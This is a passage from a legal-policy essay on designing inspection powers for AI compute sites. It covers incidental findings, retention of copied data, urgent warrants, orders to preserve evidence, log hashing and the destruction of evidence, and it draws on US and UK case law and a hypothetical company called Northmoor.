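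Suppose the training engineer is reading the job records, as the judge allowed, and finds an entry labelled as a test of a model's ability to design pathogens. The law requires developers to report such tests, and nobody has reported this one.

Under the plain view doctrine, American courts usually let officers use evidence they come across this way, but not search for more. In *United States v. Carey* (1999), a detective searching a computer for evidence of drug dealing opened an image file and found child pornography, then opened many more image files. The appeals court accepted that he had found the first by accident, but excluded the rest because he had abandoned the search the judge had approved. The *Deutsche Bahn* judgment makes a similar distinction in the EU.

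So the engineer should note the entry and the time, but not open the test results. The lead inspector seals a copy of the entry, tells Northmoor, and reports it to the judge within a day. If the inspectorate wants to see the results, it has to apply for a new authorisation, with its own question and limits. The team finishes the original inspection in the meantime.

The stricter rule proposed in the baseball case would have required the government to ignore the entry altogether. Applied to compute inspections, it would remove any temptation to use one as an excuse to look for something else. But it would be strange if inspectors had to keep quiet about a model that could help somebody start an epidemic. A sensible compromise would let inspectors report a serious and immediate danger at once to an official named in the law, but require a judge's permission before the inspectorate used any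 other unexpected find as evidence.

Keeping old copies can raise the same problem later. In 2003 army investigators copied the computers of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, because they suspected one of his clients. They kept everything, and in 2006 the government got a second warrant to search the same copies for evidence that Ganias had evaded tax. A panel of appeals judges ruled in 2014 that the government should not have kept the irrelevant files for so long. The full court upheld his conviction in 2016 because the investigators had acted in good faith, but it did not decide whether keeping the files was lawful. The 14-day deadline in the sample avoids that question because no irrelevant files would be left to search.

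### When evidence could disappear

Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister who believes the need is urgent can issue a warrant without a commissioner's approval. A commissioner must then decide by the end of the third working day after the day of issue, so a warrant issued on a Friday can run until the following Wednesday. If the commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and she can order the agency to destroy what it collected. Anything the agency did under the warrant before it ended remains lawful under the Act.

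British figures for one comparable power suggest that urgent authorisations need not become a routine way around the judge. According to IPCO, police forces obtained 203 authorisations for intrusive surveillance, such as listening devices in homes or cars, in 2024, and nine of them were urgent.

Using the procedure unchanged would still be a mistake. A model with 10¹² weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. A commissioner who refused approval on Wednesday could order the inspectorate to destroy its copy, but the inspectorate might already have had the model for five days. An urgent power for AI should therefore let officials preserve evidence but not read it.

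The Supreme Court approved something similar in *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001). Police officers believed a man had marijuana in his home and would destroy it, so they kept him from going in alone for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant. They did not search the home until they had the warrant.

In the Northmoor case, the director could order the company on 7 June to keep its job records, logs and checkpoints, and to send the court a hash of each log within two hours. The judge could later use the hashes to check whether anyone had changed the logs. Hall 4 could keep serving customers. The director would have to tell the judge about the order the same day, and the order would lapse after 24 hours unless the judge confirmed it.

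This protects the records only from the moment Northmoor sends the hashes, so a dishonest company would use the two hours to doctor its logs first. The law could prevent that by requiring every large site to deposit hashes of its logs each night, even when not under suspicion, which would cost very little. Northmoor would then have had to falsify its logs in April, before it knew which records the inspectors would want.

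Somebody may also destroy evidence while inspectors are on site. If the forensic examiner noticed on the second day that somebody was deleting files from a server in another hall, she would have no authority to open them. But she should be able to order staff to stop and to disconnect the server's storage while the lead inspector called the judge on duty. If Northmoor had already deleted the files, the judge could draw conclusions from the deletion. In American civil cases, a court can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that destroyed them, but only if that party meant to keep them from the other side. An AI law could apply the same rule, so that a company would not gain by deliberately destroying its logs.
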